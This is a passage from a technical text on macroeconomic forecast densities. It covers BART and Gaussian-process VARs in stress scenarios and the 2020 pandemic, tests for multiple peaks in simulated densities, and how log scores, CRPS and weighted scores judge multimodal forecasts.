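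The regression formula probably understates the uncertainty in b, because it treats the errors as known. In a BART VAR, every posterior draw has different trees and therefore different errors. The value of b can vary across draws because their trees fail to predict different past movements in the NFCI and growth.

The calculation also depends on how the forecaster weights the draws. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer give every posterior draw the same weight in the scenario as in the ordinary forecast. One could instead treat the assumed NFCI as an observation and give more weight to the draws that make it more likely. At k = 20, a draw with a 5 percent larger σ would then get about a hundred million times the weight of an otherwise identical draw, so a handful of draws would determine the forecast. Equal weighting avoids this, but the forecast then combines the responses of many models that all give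 the scenario almost no probability.

### Could the draws fall into two groups?

A wide range of values for b makes the density wide, and values spread unevenly make it skewed. The density has a second peak only if the draws cluster around different centres.

An extreme scenario can reveal groups that an ordinary forecast would hide. If b is b₁ in one group and b₂ in the other, their centres are |b₁ − b₂| × kσ apart, a distance that grows in proportion to k. The spread within each group also grows, but more slowly at first. For two groups of equal size and precision, the density has two peaks if the difference between b₁ and b₂, multiplied by σ/s, exceeds

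2√(1/k² + 1/T).

With T = 168, the required difference is 0.68 at k = 3, 0.24 at k = 11 and 0.18 at k = 20.

The draws may differ in how they account for 2008, though Pfarrhofer and Stelzer do not test this hypothesis. In some draws, the trees could explain the collapse in growth and the jump in the NFCI from conditions in previous quarters. The errors for the crisis quarters would then be small, and b would depend mainly on ordinary quarters. In other draws, the trees could fail to explain the crisis, leaving large errors in both series, and a few such quarters can change a regression slope substantially.

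Suppose there are 165 ordinary quarters and three crisis quarters. Measure all errors in units of their standard deviation in ordinary quarters, where b is −0.1. If the trees explain the crisis, b stays at −0.1. If they do not, let each crisis quarter have an NFCI error of 6 and a growth error of −4. The slope is then

b = −(0.1 × 165 + 3 × 6 × 4) / (165 + 3 × 6²) = −0.32.

If the draws split evenly between the two kinds, the forecast density has a single peak when the assumed NFCI is 5 or 11 standard deviations above its prediction. At 20 standard deviations, the centres are 4.5 units apart and the density has two shallow peaks. This resembles the published pattern, in which hints of a second peak emerge only as the scenario becomes extreme. But with a 70 to 30 split in either direction, the smaller group would appear only as a shoulder.

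The stress-test results give the hypothesis some indirect support, because they show that two versions of the same model can divide unusual quarters differently between signal and noise, with large effects on a recession scenario. But these are separate models, and the hypothesis is that both treatments appear within one posterior.

The structure of BART makes the posterior for b less likely to split into groups. With 250 trees and a historical range of 25 points for growth, a leaf value has a prior standard deviation of only 0.4 points. To explain an 8-point shortfall in growth, about 20 trees would each have to contribute a full standard deviation. Some draws could use five trees for the crisis and others ten or fifteen, so the fit to 2008 could vary smoothly from draw to draw. The posterior for b would then be wide and perhaps skewed, but not multimodal.

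Anyone with the posterior draws could test the hypothesis by plotting b against the fitted value of growth for 2008Q4. Two clusters would support it, and a continuous cloud would count against it. The hypothesis can also be checked against the employment density, whose peaks are about 2 points apart. Two equally spread groups can produce these peaks only if each has a standard deviation below 1 point. If k is about 20 and the regression formula holds, the remaining error in employment growth must then have a standard deviation below about 0.54 points at an annual rate. A larger value would make the two groups an unlikely explanation for the second peak.

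### Simulation and the choice of prior

The second peak may also be an artifact of the simulation. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer plot smoothed densities of simulated values, and a small number of draws can produce a small bump in a thin tail. They do not test the number of peaks or report how much the curves would change if the simulation were repeated. A later section covers methods for doing both, which apply to any simulated density.

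BART's algorithm makes small changes to one tree at a time, so it can take a long time to move between very different sets of trees. *A Mixing Time Lower Bound for a Simplified Version of BART* (2022) warns that different runs may therefore produce somewhat different results. If a run spends too long near one set of trees, the draws can form groups with the wrong weights.

Tan, Ronen and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Computational Efficiency of Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* that a slightly modified BART algorithm can take longer to reach the best-fitting sets of trees as the sample grows. This happens because the posterior over sets of trees has several peaks, and moving between them gets harder with more data. Different sets of trees can give the same function, so the posterior for the forecast need not have several peaks. They also found that using more trees greatly reduces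 the problem. With 250 trees and only 168 quarters, slow movement between peaks is a smaller concern here than in most applications of BART.

The diagnostics in Clark and colleagues are also fairly reassuring. They kept 15,000 draws from each run. For fullBART with a tree-based variance and all 23 variables, successive draws of the fitted values were correlated, so the 15,000 were equivalent to about 550 to 700 independent draws. That is plenty for estimating a mean but not many for estimating a small peak, since a peak with 3 percent of the probability would contain only about 20 effective draws. For the plain BART VAR with constant variance, the version closest to the one in the 2018 scenario, the equivalent number was about 1,900 to 3,300.

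Pfarrhofer and Stelzer also did not repeat the scenario with other priors, though the choice of prior could change how much of a crisis the trees explain. Their prior makes every lag of every variable equally likely to appear in a splitting rule. Lima, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Minnesota BART*, propose a prior that favours a variable's own lags and recent quarters, as many linear VARs do. On US data from 1965 to 2019, it forecast better than the standard BART prior, particularly the densities for inflation and the federal funds rate. In the stress scenario, such a prior would make the trees less likely to use past financial conditions to explain growth. More of the 2008 collapse could remain in the errors, which would make b more negative and the first-quarter forecast worse.

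*A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors* (2025) adds a few common factors, estimated with trees, to a linear VAR. In the second quarter, the linear part would extrapolate from an NFCI of 6, which a pure sum of trees would not do, so the scenario could have larger effects after 2018Q1 as well.

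## Forecasting through the pandemic with nonlinear VARs

In the spring of 2020 the data were extreme, whereas the 2018 stress scenario applied an extreme assumed shock to an ordinary starting point. Forecasting the next quarter in 2020 therefore depended on the value of F far from all past observations. Past data contain almost no information about F there, so the form of the model largely determines the forecast.

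### What each model does beyond the data

Suppose a forecaster has 100 past quarters of data and one predictor, x, measured in standard deviations from its average. Next quarter's growth, relative to its average, has been about 0.5x plus a normal shock with a standard deviation of 1. In those 100 quarters x was never below −2.5, but now it is −10.

A linear regression extends its fitted line, so the forecast is centred on −5. The slope has a standard error of 0.1, which adds a standard deviation of 1 at this distance. The predictive density is symmetric, with a single peak at a growth rate far below anything in the sample.

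A regression tree's prediction is constant beyond its last split. If the last split on a predictor x is at −1.5, and growth averaged −1 in the seven quarters with x below that value, the tree forecasts −1 whether x is −2 or −10. If every posterior draw has this split, the predictive density is a narrow bell curve centred on −1, the growth rate of an ordinary bad quarter. The density becomes skewed or multimodal only if different draws group the present with different past quarters.

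A Gaussian process is a prior over functions. It treats the function's values at any set of points as jointly normal, and a formula called a kernel sets their covariance. Hauzenberger, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Process Vector Autoregressions and Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, use the kernel

k(x, x′) = ξ exp(−κ(x − x′)²/2).

Here ξ is the prior variance of the function, and a larger κ lets the function bend more quickly. In their illustration, which relates US GDP growth to the previous quarter's macroeconomic uncertainty, κ = 0.01 gives almost a straight line. With κ = 0.1, the curve is nearly flat at low uncertainty, falls steeply as uncertainty rises, and levels off when uncertainty is very high.

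This kernel is stationary, so it depends only on the difference between the two points, and it shrinks as they move apart, which leaves function values at distant points almost unrelated. For example, if the prior mean is zero and the only data point fixes the function at −1 for x = −2, the function at x is normal with mean −ρ and variance ξ(1 − ρ²), where ρ = exp(−κ(x + 2)²/2). With ξ = 1 and κ = 0.25, ρ is 0.61 at x = −4 and 0.0003 at x = −10. As x moves away from −2, the forecast returns to average growth and its variance rises toward the full prior variance. With more data points, the function would follow its recent slope for a short distance before turning back.

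The table gives the centre of each one-step density, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Predictor x | Linear regression | Tree | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.0 (1.02) | −1.0 (1.07) | −1.0 (1.00) |
| −4 | −2.0 (1.08) | −1.0 (1.07) | −0.6 (1.28) |
| −10 | −5.0 (1.42) | −1.0 (1.07) | 0.0 (1.41) |

For given values of ξ and κ, the Gaussian process forecast is exactly normal. Averaging over uncertain values fattens the tails but cannot add a peak in this example. Each normal density in the mixture has a mean between −1 and 0 and a standard deviation of at least 1, so it is concave between those two points. With more data, a nearly straight function and a quickly bending one could both fit well but give very different forecasts at −10, and the density could then have two peaks.

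If growth in the next period is −9, the linear regression has the best log score, at −5.2, compared with −29.0 for the tree and −21.5 for the Gaussian process. If growth returns to its average, the linear regression has the worst score, at −7.5, compared with −1.4 for the tree and −1.3 for the Gaussian process. Both kinds of outcome occurred in 2020, when output collapsed and then rebounded.

Forecasters can change this behaviour by combining models. A Gaussian process whose prior mean is 0.5x instead of zero would return to that line, so its forecast at x = −10 would be centred on −5. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021) point out in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* that ordinary trees and forests do not extrapolate, but that some machine-learning methods do when forecasters add a linear dynamic component.

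In the VAR of Hauzenberger and colleagues, the prior variance of the function also rises in proportion to the variance of the shocks, so the function can shift further in volatile quarters. If the error variance in the example is nine times its usual level, the standard deviation at x = −10 rises to 4.2, and the log score for growth of −9 improves from −21.5 to −4.6. Their data stop in 2019, so they did not test this in the pandemic.

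In *Nowcasting with Mixed Frequency Data Using Gaussian Processes*, Hauzenberger, Marcellino and colleagues (2024) used monthly indicators to forecast US GDP growth from 1990 to mid-2023, including the pandemic. They compared many versions of each model. For the next quarter, replacing a linear function with a Gaussian process lowered the CRPS by 12 to 17 percent on average, and replacing it with trees lowered it by 6 to 10 percent. For the current quarter, when more data are available, the Gaussian process versions ranged from 4 percent better to 11 percent worse than the linear ones on average. However, the most consistently accurate single specification for GDP was a Gaussian process with stochastic volatility and only 12 monthly indicators.

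### Nowcasts for four euro area countries

A nowcast is an estimate for the current quarter, made before the official figure appears. In *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs*, Huber, Koop and colleagues (2020) nowcast GDP growth for Germany, Spain, France and Italy with a BART VAR and a linear VAR. Their data run from 2005 to the second quarter of 2020 and include GDP, industrial production, economic sentiment, car registrations, the purchasing managers' index and a one-year interest rate. They evaluate one nowcast per month from 2011 onward, each based on the data available at the time.

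For the second quarter of 2020, the BART VAR's densities were widely dispersed and had fat tails. They were often asymmetric and sometimes had several peaks. The linear VAR's densities stayed closer to Gaussian.

Disagreement between posterior draws is only one possible source of these shapes. The model runs in monthly steps, so a nowcast made early in the quarter covers several of them. It also treats monthly GDP growth as unobserved, because statistical offices publish only the quarterly figure, and this makes the starting value uncertain. Either feature would make the density non-Gaussian even if F were known.

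To see how the draws can disagree, suppose that industrial production and sentiment both collapsed in one past month, when GDP fell by 10 percent. Sentiment has since recovered, but industrial production has not. A tree that splits on industrial production groups the present with the month of the collapse and forecasts −10 percent, while a tree that splits on sentiment groups it with ordinary months and forecasts, say, 0. Both splits divide the past data in the same way, so they fit equally well, and under a prior that treats the two variables alike, each gets a weight of one half.

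With one tree, the forecast density has a peak near each value, but adding trees can merge the peaks. If 20 trees each account for a twentieth of the fall and the variable in each is chosen independently, the expected value is centred on −5 with a standard deviation of 1.1. The density then has one broad peak halfway between the two values. Huber and colleagues used 250 trees, so multiple peaks in their densities must come from many trees changing together between draws or from one of the other two sources.

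The BART VAR's advantage over the linear VAR is much clearer for density forecasts than for point forecasts. The table shows scores for nowcasts made in the third month of each quarter, with the BART VAR first and the linear VAR second in each cell. Lower values are better for the root mean squared error (RMSE), and higher values are better for the log score, which is summed over all quarters.

| Country | RMSE, 2011–2019 | RMSE, 2011–2020Q2 | Log score, 2011–2020Q2 |
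|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.54 / 0.54 | 1.61 / 1.00 | −86 / −144 |
| Spain | 0.35 / 0.40 | 2.81 / 2.96 | −368 / −682 |
| France | 0.31 / 0.30 | 2.06 / 1.50 | −753 / −1,142 |
| Italy | 0.30 / 0.33 | 1.76 / 1.56 | −314 / −593 |

Once the pandemic was included, the BART VAR had the better log score in all 12 combinations of four countries and three months, but the lower RMSE in only four. One would expect this if the forecasts from trees stay near past outcomes while those from a linear model fall with the indicators.

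Huber and colleagues attribute the better log scores to predictive densities that widened early enough. The monthly scores support this for the second quarter but not for the first. The next table gives the BART VAR's log score for each nowcast in 2020.

| Country | January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −30 | −23 | −32 | −350 | −6 | −5 |
| Spain | −190 | −337 | −322 | −538 | −7 | −5 |
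| France | −925 | −721 | −697 | −1,919 | −4 | −4 |
| Italy | −319 | −292 | −308 | −6 | −4 | −4 |

A log score of −925 under a normal density means that the outcome was about 43 standard deviations from the centre. The first-quarter densities were therefore far too narrow, and so were most of those made in April. The scores recovered in April in Italy and in May in three other countries. Under the study's release calendar, May was the first month in which the model had first-quarter GDP and March industrial production. The trees widened the forecast after a collapse had entered the sample, but they gave little warning of the first one.

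Part of the widening comes from small leaves with uncertain values, as in the BART VARs for US data. The prior also becomes looser, because it scales with the range of past outcomes. If growth has ranged from −4 to 2, the prior standard deviation of the sum of trees is 1.5. One quarter at −10 doubles the range and raises the prior standard deviation to 3.

Huber and colleagues also added new COVID-19 infections and an index of mobility from Google data, with both set to zero before 2020. This made the densities much wider, and France's log score for April improved from −1,919 to −9. They compare the effect to an intercept that can change suddenly in January 2020. The result shows that a short series can help a tree model separate unusual conditions from normal ones, but it is weaker evidence about real-time forecasting, since nobody had a reason to include infection counts before the pandemic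 began.

Calibration was poor even with the improvement from trees. Huber and colleagues converted the PITs to normal values, which should have a variance of 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. For third-month nowcasts over the full period, the variance ranged from 5 to 20 with the BART VAR and from 9 to 36 with the linear VAR. Both models' densities were too narrow on average, despite the wide ones in the second quarter of 2020.

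### When a nonlinear model gives a narrower forecast

Nonlinearity does not necessarily widen a forecast. In *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model*, Chernis, Mumtaz and colleagues (2025) summarised 105 quarterly US series with a few unobserved factors. The factors follow a linear VAR, and each series is an unknown function of the current factors plus a normal error. Each function has a Gaussian process prior.

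As in fullBART, next quarter's shock passes through a nonlinear function in that same quarter, so the one-step-ahead density of growth can be skewed even if the forecaster knows every parameter and the current factors.

Chernis and colleagues compared one-year-ahead densities for output growth around the pandemic from a nonlinear model with those from a linear factor model, both with four factors and stochastic volatility. The nonlinear model's densities were tighter and put more probability near the outcomes, most clearly in the calmer years from 2021 to 2023. Because the comparison concerns one-year-ahead forecasts in the aftermath of the collapse, it does not show that the nonlinear model's next-quarter densities were tighter in early 2020.

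A curved function can narrow a forecast because its slope differs between good and bad times. Suppose growth moves by 0.2 points per unit of a factor in good times and by 1 point in bad times, and a linear model uses 0.6 throughout. If next quarter's factor has a standard deviation of 2 and the other shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the linear forecast has a standard deviation of 1.56. The nonlinear forecast has a standard deviation of 1.08 well inside the good range and 2.24 well inside the bad one.

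The error variance could also contribute. In both models, stochastic volatility applies only to the factors, while each series' own error has a constant variance. Suppose this error has a standard deviation of 2 in 200 ordinary quarters, and the model then misses one pandemic quarter by 30 points. The estimated standard deviation would rise to 2.9 for every later forecast. A nonlinear function that explains part of the collapse would limit this increase. Chernis and colleagues do not separate the two effects, but they note that stochastic volatility cannot account for the difference, since both models have it.

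They also scored forecasts of output, payroll employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate from 1992 to 2023. One quarter ahead, the best nonlinear version improved the joint energy score by nearly 14 percent over the linear benchmark, compared with about 9 percent when the evaluation stopped in 2019. Much of the gain came from the federal funds rate, especially when it was close to zero. The best improvement for output was about 7 percent and was not statistically significant.

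The nonlinear models did not improve forecasts of payroll employment one quarter ahead, and they did even worse relative to the linear benchmark before the 2008 crisis. This weakness disappeared at horizons of one and two years. Over the calm period from 1992 to 2007, a linear model with two factors produced the best joint forecasts one quarter ahead. It beat the benchmark by 4 percent, while the best nonlinear version beat it by 1 percent. The flexible functions therefore helped most when the data included a crisis or interest rates near zero.

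In *A Nonparametric Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors*, Clark, Huber and Koop (2025) found less benefit for output forecasts from adding tree-based factors to a linear VAR. In forecasts of GDP growth from 2002 to 2023, the combined model's CRPS was 2 to 7 percent worse than a linear VAR's. Its relative accuracy improved briefly around the outbreak of the pandemic at some horizons, but the scores were very similar when the evaluation stopped in 2019. They report scores rather than densities for 2020, so their results do not show whether the forecasts were skewed or had extra peaks.

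### Treating 2020 as an outlier

A forecaster can instead keep the linear VAR and treat the pandemic quarters as unusually large shocks, mainly to protect the coefficients. In the example above, adding one quarter in which x was −10 and growth then rebounded to 8 changes the estimated slope from 0.5 to −0.15, reversing the sign of a relationship that held for 100 quarters. If the model assumes that the shock in that quarter had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the observation gets a hundredth of the usual weight and the slope is 0.49.

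Huber and colleagues describe two early studies that dropped or down-weighted the pandemic observations. Schorfheide and Song got better forecasts from their VAR when they estimated it only on data up to 2019. Lenza and Primiceri let the error variance jump, which gives the pandemic observations much less weight. They concluded that dropping these observations may be acceptable for estimating the coefficients but not for forecasting, because it greatly understates uncertainty.

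The difference is easy to see in the density. Suppose the forecast is centred on m, and next quarter's shock has a standard deviation of 1 in normal conditions and 5 if the turbulence continues. A forecaster who drops the pandemic data uses N(m, 1) and puts the chance of missing by more than 5 points below one in a million. A forecaster who gives continued turbulence a probability of one half uses

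0.5 N(m, 1) + 0.5 N(m, 25),

and the chance is 16 percent. This density has fat tails, with a kurtosis of 5.6, but it is symmetric and has one peak. The outlier treatment therefore represents a possible second collapse as a larger chance of extreme growth in either direction. A tree model with a separate leaf for the pandemic can put a peak at the collapse itself.

How volatility evolves determines how long the forecast stays wide. Suppose the error variance rises to 100 times its normal level, and its logarithm then moves a tenth of the way back to normal each quarter. A year later, the standard deviation is still 4.5 times normal. If the model instead treats the initial jump as a one-off outlier, the forecast returns to its usual width immediately. A gradual decline suits a continuing crisis, but it makes forecasts too wide if the economy settles quickly.

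An outlier model can also produce skew or extra peaks if the unusual shocks have a nonzero mean. *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (2023) combines a linear VAR with shocks from a mixture of normals, each with its own mean and covariance. If 5 percent of the shocks in such a model come from a normal with mean −8 and standard deviation 3, and the rest come from N(0, 1), the one-step density has a small second peak even though the expected value is linear in past data.

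Tree models can keep pandemic data from distorting forecasts for ordinary times, much as dropping the data does. Huber and colleagues illustrate this with a single tree for German GDP. When they added the pandemic data, one split on very low industrial production put the six months of 2020 in their own branch, and the rest of the tree did not change. Unlike a model estimated without those months, the tree will use them if industrial production collapses again. Its forecast will then rest on six observations from one episode, even if the new collapse has a different cause.

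## Testing a forecast distribution that may have several peaks

A second peak in a published forecast may belong to the model's predictive density, or it may come from the way the forecaster simulated and plotted it. More simulation can settle which. Testing whether two-peaked forecasts are more accurate than simpler ones requires comparing them with outcomes, which accumulate slowly because two-peaked forecasts are so rare.

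### Smoothing simulated draws

For n simulated values X₁, ..., Xₙ, the kernel density estimate is

f̂(x) = (1/(nh)) Σ K((x − Xᵢ)/h).

K is usually the standard normal density, and the bandwidth h sets the amount of smoothing. The number of peaks can depend heavily on h, as a well-known data set on stamp thickness shows. Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2016), in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, plotted the estimated density of thickness for 485 Mexican stamps from 1872, using two standard bandwidths. By their calculations, the estimate has at most four peaks if the bandwidth is at least 0.0028 and more than seven if it is below 0.0015. One standard rule gives 0.0039 and the other 0.0012, so the first curve has at most four peaks and the second has more than seven.

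Sampling noise matters most in the tails, where a crisis peak would appear. The standard error of the density estimate at x is roughly √(0.28 f(x)/(nh)). With 3,000 independent draws, a bandwidth of 0.2 standard deviations and a true density of 0.02 (about a twentieth of a normal curve's height at its centre), the standard error is 15 percent of the density, so a bump of that size in the tail could easily be noise.

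The tests below are useful when a forecaster cannot get the forecast distribution by averaging normal densities across posterior draws, as with IQ-BART, or when a paper reports only simulated values.

### The critical bandwidth

Bernard Silverman proposed in 1981 to measure how much smoothing it takes to remove a peak. The critical bandwidth for k peaks is the smallest bandwidth h at which the kernel estimate has at most k peaks. This definition is unambiguous with a normal kernel, because the number of peaks never rises as h increases. *Bump hunting with non-Gaussian kernels* notes that this property is not guaranteed for other kernels.

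In the running example, 0.7 N(2, 1) + 0.3 N(−4, 1), smoothing with a normal kernel of bandwidth h raises each component's standard deviation from 1 to √(1 + h²) and leaves the centres 6 apart. With these weights, the second peak disappears once the centres are only about 2.7 of these larger standard deviations apart, which happens at h = 1.97.

A forecaster should divide the critical bandwidth by the standard deviation of the density before comparing forecasts. Doubling every growth rate doubles the critical bandwidth without changing the shape, so a crisis forecast can have a higher value just because it is wider. Scaling can even reverse the ranking of two densities. An equal mixture of N(2, 1) and N(−2, 1) has a critical bandwidth of 1.73, which is lower than in the running example. But its standard deviation is also lower, at 2.24 compared with 2.93, so its scaled value is higher, at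 0.77 compared with 0.67.

Silverman's test of one peak against more than one checks whether the critical bandwidth is larger than a density with one peak would produce by chance.

1. Find the critical bandwidth h₁ of the n draws.
2. Pick n of the draws at random with replacement and add normal noise with standard deviation h₁ to each. This simulates from the least-smoothed estimate that still has one peak.
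3. Shrink the new values by the factor 1/√(1 + h₁²/σ²), where σ² is the variance of the original draws. The added noise would otherwise make the new sample too spread out.
4. Find the critical bandwidth of the new sample, and repeat many times. The p-value is the share of samples whose critical bandwidth is at least h₁.

Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues found the test very conservative in general, so it rejects a single peak too rarely, although it sometimes does so too often. Peter Hall and Matthew York showed that the bootstrap does not reproduce the right distribution even in large samples, and proposed a correction factor for the one-peak case. When a density has long tails, a few stray values can determine h₁, because removing the bumps they create takes far more smoothing than the centre needs. Hall and York therefore count peaks only within a chosen interval. This suits growth forecasts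 with fat tails, but the forecaster should fix the interval before looking at the bumps.

Software is easy to find. *Multimode* (2018) describes an R package with both versions of the test, and *critband* (2026) describes one for Python.

### The dip test

Hartigan's dip test, which Mitchell and colleagues applied to their quantile-based forecasts, needs no bandwidth. As *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) sets it out, the dip of a cumulative distribution F is

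Dip(F) = min over single-peaked G of max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|.

The dip of a set of forecast draws is the largest vertical gap between their empirical distribution function and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. The dip test compares this value with the dips of samples of the same size from a uniform distribution.

The running example has a dip of only about 0.05, although its density nearly vanishes between the peaks. Cumulative probabilities change slowly, so a single-peaked distribution can stay within 5 percentage points of this one everywhere. The uniform distribution is also a demanding benchmark because it is as flat as a single-peaked density can be and produces larger dips than a bell curve. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues call the resulting test extremely conservative. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) reports that Silverman's test has more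 power in moderate to large samples. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues recommend combining the two tests by using a statistic equivalent to the dip in the one-peak case and simulating its distribution from a modified kernel estimate at the critical bandwidth.

Both tests treat the draws as independent data, and a forecaster can produce as many draws as the computer allows. With enough draws, even a peak that holds two millionths of the probability becomes statistically significant. A small p-value therefore shows that the peak is not simulation noise, but not that the peak is large or that the economy has two likely outcomes.

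### Repeating the simulation and changing its inputs

Successive posterior draws are usually correlated, so the tests find peaks too often. Running several chains from different starting points is a more direct check. Suppose the lower peak holds 3 percent of the probability and each chain is equivalent to 600 independent draws. The share of draws below the trough should then have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points and fall between 1.6 and 4.4 percent in nearly all chains. If the share is 10 percent in one chain and zero in another, the algorithm has not moved freely between the two groups of parameter values, and the estimated relative heights of the peaks are unreliable.

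Once stable chains show that the peak is a feature of the posterior, the next step is to check how much it depends on the prior. In a tree model, a forecaster can change the number of trees, the prior variance of the leaf values and the prior on which variables the trees use. In a Gaussian process, the forecaster can change the parameter that controls how quickly the function can bend. A peak that appears under only one reasonable setting reflects that setting more than the data.

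Leaving out one crisis at a time is the most informative check for macroeconomic data. The forecaster should drop the whole episode, because neighbouring crisis quarters contain much the same information. If a peak in the 2008 forecast disappears when the estimation excludes 2008 and 2009, the earlier crises alone did not support it. This would not prove the peak false, since a rare event may have only one precedent, but it would show that the peak represents a possible repeat of 2008.

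### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance splits a forecast's variance into a part due to future shocks and a part due to parameter uncertainty. The first part is the average error variance across posterior draws, and the second is the variance of the forecast means across those draws. Both are easy to compute from output that most programs already store.

A regime-switching model needs a third term, because even a forecaster who knows every parameter doesn't know the regime. Suppose growth is N(2, 1) in expansions and N(−4, 1) in recessions, and the probability of recession is 0.1 in half the posterior draws and 0.5 in the other half. The average probability is 0.3, so the forecast density is the same as in the running example. Its variance of 8.56 splits into three parts.

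| Source | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks within a regime | 1 in both regimes | 1.00 |
| Regime, for given parameters | average of 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² and 0.5 × 0.5 × 6² | 6.12 |
| Parameters | variance of the expected values 1.4 and −1.0 | 1.44 |

A longer sample would reduce only the last part. A forecaster who used only two parts and treated the regimes' means as if they came from different posterior draws would attribute 7.56 to parameter uncertainty and wrongly conclude that more data could remove nearly all of it.

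It also helps to plot the density for a few individual posterior draws, because the variance shares do not locate the peaks. If each draw's density has one peak and only the average has two, the two peaks come from differences between draws. In the regime-switching case just described, each draw's density has two peaks. The forecaster has to simulate many outcomes from each draw to make the same comparison for forecasts several quarters ahead, or for a model such as fullBART in which shocks pass through trees.

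### Two scores for the same forecast

A scoring rule gives a number to each pair of a forecast and an outcome. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. The two most common proper rules in macroeconomics are the log score, log p(y), where p is the forecast density, and the CRPS,

CRPS = ∫ (P(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

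where P is the forecast's cumulative distribution, and 1{y ≤ z} equals one if the outcome is at or below z and zero otherwise. Higher log scores are better, as are lower values of the CRPS. At each threshold z, the integrand is the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below z.

The CRPS also has a form that suits simulated draws. *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) writes it as

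CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent values from the forecast. Replacing the expectations with averages over draws gives an estimate without any smoothing.

Suppose growth follows the mixture distribution in the running example. One forecaster reports that mixture, and another reports a normal distribution with the same mean (0.2) and variance (8.56). The mixture's expected log score is −2.03, which is 0.47 higher than the normal's −2.49. Its expected CRPS is 1.59, about 6 percent lower than the normal's 1.70.

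Compared with a forecaster who knows which component applies, the mixture forecaster loses log score only through uncertainty about the component, and the loss is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.61. The normal forecaster loses ½ log 8.56 = 1.07, because a single bell curve must be wide enough to cover both outcomes. The mixture forecaster's gain over the normal forecaster is the difference, 0.46, which the slight overlap of the two components raises to 0.47.

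The CRPS compares cumulative distributions. When the mixture is true, the expected difference between the two scores is

∫ (P_normal(z) − P_mixture(z))² dz = 0.11.

The two cumulative distributions never differ by more than 0.20, so the squared differences are small. At growth of −1, the normal's density is about 28 times the mixture's, but its cumulative probability is only 0.04 higher.

Percentages of a CRPS and differences in log scores are in different units, so it is fairer to compare the sample size each score requires to detect the better forecast. The usual test is the Diebold-Mariano test, which divides the average score difference by its standard error. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.70 for the log score and 0.25 for the CRPS. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the better forecast in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the test requires about 18 forecasts with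 the log score and about 42 with the CRPS.

The scores for particular outcomes explain more.

| Outcome | Log score, mixture | Log score, normal | CRPS, mixture | CRPS, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the upper peak | −1.28 | −2.18 | 0.77 | 1.11 |
| −1, the trough | −5.42 | −2.08 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| −4, the lower peak | −2.12 | −3.02 | 2.85 | 2.75 |

The mixture's CRPS is twice as bad when growth lands on the lower peak, at −4, as when it lands in the trough, at −1. The score depends on distance, and −4 is further than −1 from most of the forecast's probability. *Forecasting under model uncertainty* (2018) uses a regime model with multimodal forecasts and argues that sensitivity to distance is desirable for them. That sensitivity is reasonable if a near miss is useful to the user, but it makes the CRPS a weak test of whether the forecaster was right to assign little probability to outcomes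 between two scenarios.

A single outcome in the trough lowers the mixture's log score by 3.3 points relative to the normal's, as much as the mixture gains in about seven average quarters. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) reports both the log score and the CRPS, and notes that the CRPS is less sensitive to outliers. The two scores can therefore disagree, as they did for the one-month-ahead forecasts of natural gas prices.

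Some macroeconomic studies take a common shortcut that removes the forecast's shape from the log score. They compute the mean and variance of the simulated draws, then score a normal distribution with those two values. The mixture and the normal in the example would therefore get identical scores. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) does this for US growth and inflation, and says that better approximations exist. The result is very nearly the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which is proper but, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains, depends on the forecast only through its mean and covariance. Anyone who cites a log score as evidence for a second peak should first check how it was computed.

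### Weighted scores

Forecasters who care most about recessions can give some outcomes more weight. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z) (P(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where w(z) might be 1 below some low growth rate and 0 above it. Another version weights quantiles. If q(τ) is the forecast's τ quantile, the quantile score is

QS(τ) = 2 (y − q(τ)) (τ − 1{y ≤ q(τ)}).

Averaging the quantile score over all quantile levels τ gives the CRPS. Weighting the score by (1 − τ)² before averaging emphasises the lower tail, and weighting it by τ² emphasises the upper tail.

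The log score has a weighted version as well. With weights between 0 and 1, the censored likelihood score is

w(y) log p(y) + (1 − w(y)) log(1 − ∫ w(z) p(z) dz).

If w is 1 in the lower tail and 0 elsewhere, an outcome in the tail receives its usual log score, and any other outcome receives the log of the forecast's total probability outside the tail.

Tail weights may not help detect a second peak. In the example, about two thirds of the mixture's CRPS gain over the normal comes from thresholds between −2 and 2, where the normal puts too much density in the trough and misplaces the lower side of the main peak. Counting only thresholds below −2 reduces the relative gain from 6 to about 4.5 percent. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* weights both tails with 1 − φ(y)/φ(0), where φ is the standard normal density. This weight is zero at the centre and close to 1 far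 from it, so it suits a question about extremes but can give little weight to a trough, which often lies near the centre.

Scoring the forecast probability of an event, such as negative growth, can be more informative to a reader. In the example, the true probability of negative growth is 0.32, but it is 0.47 under the normal. The expected Brier score is 0.216 for the mixture and 0.241 for the normal, so the mixture's score is about 10 percent lower, which is better.

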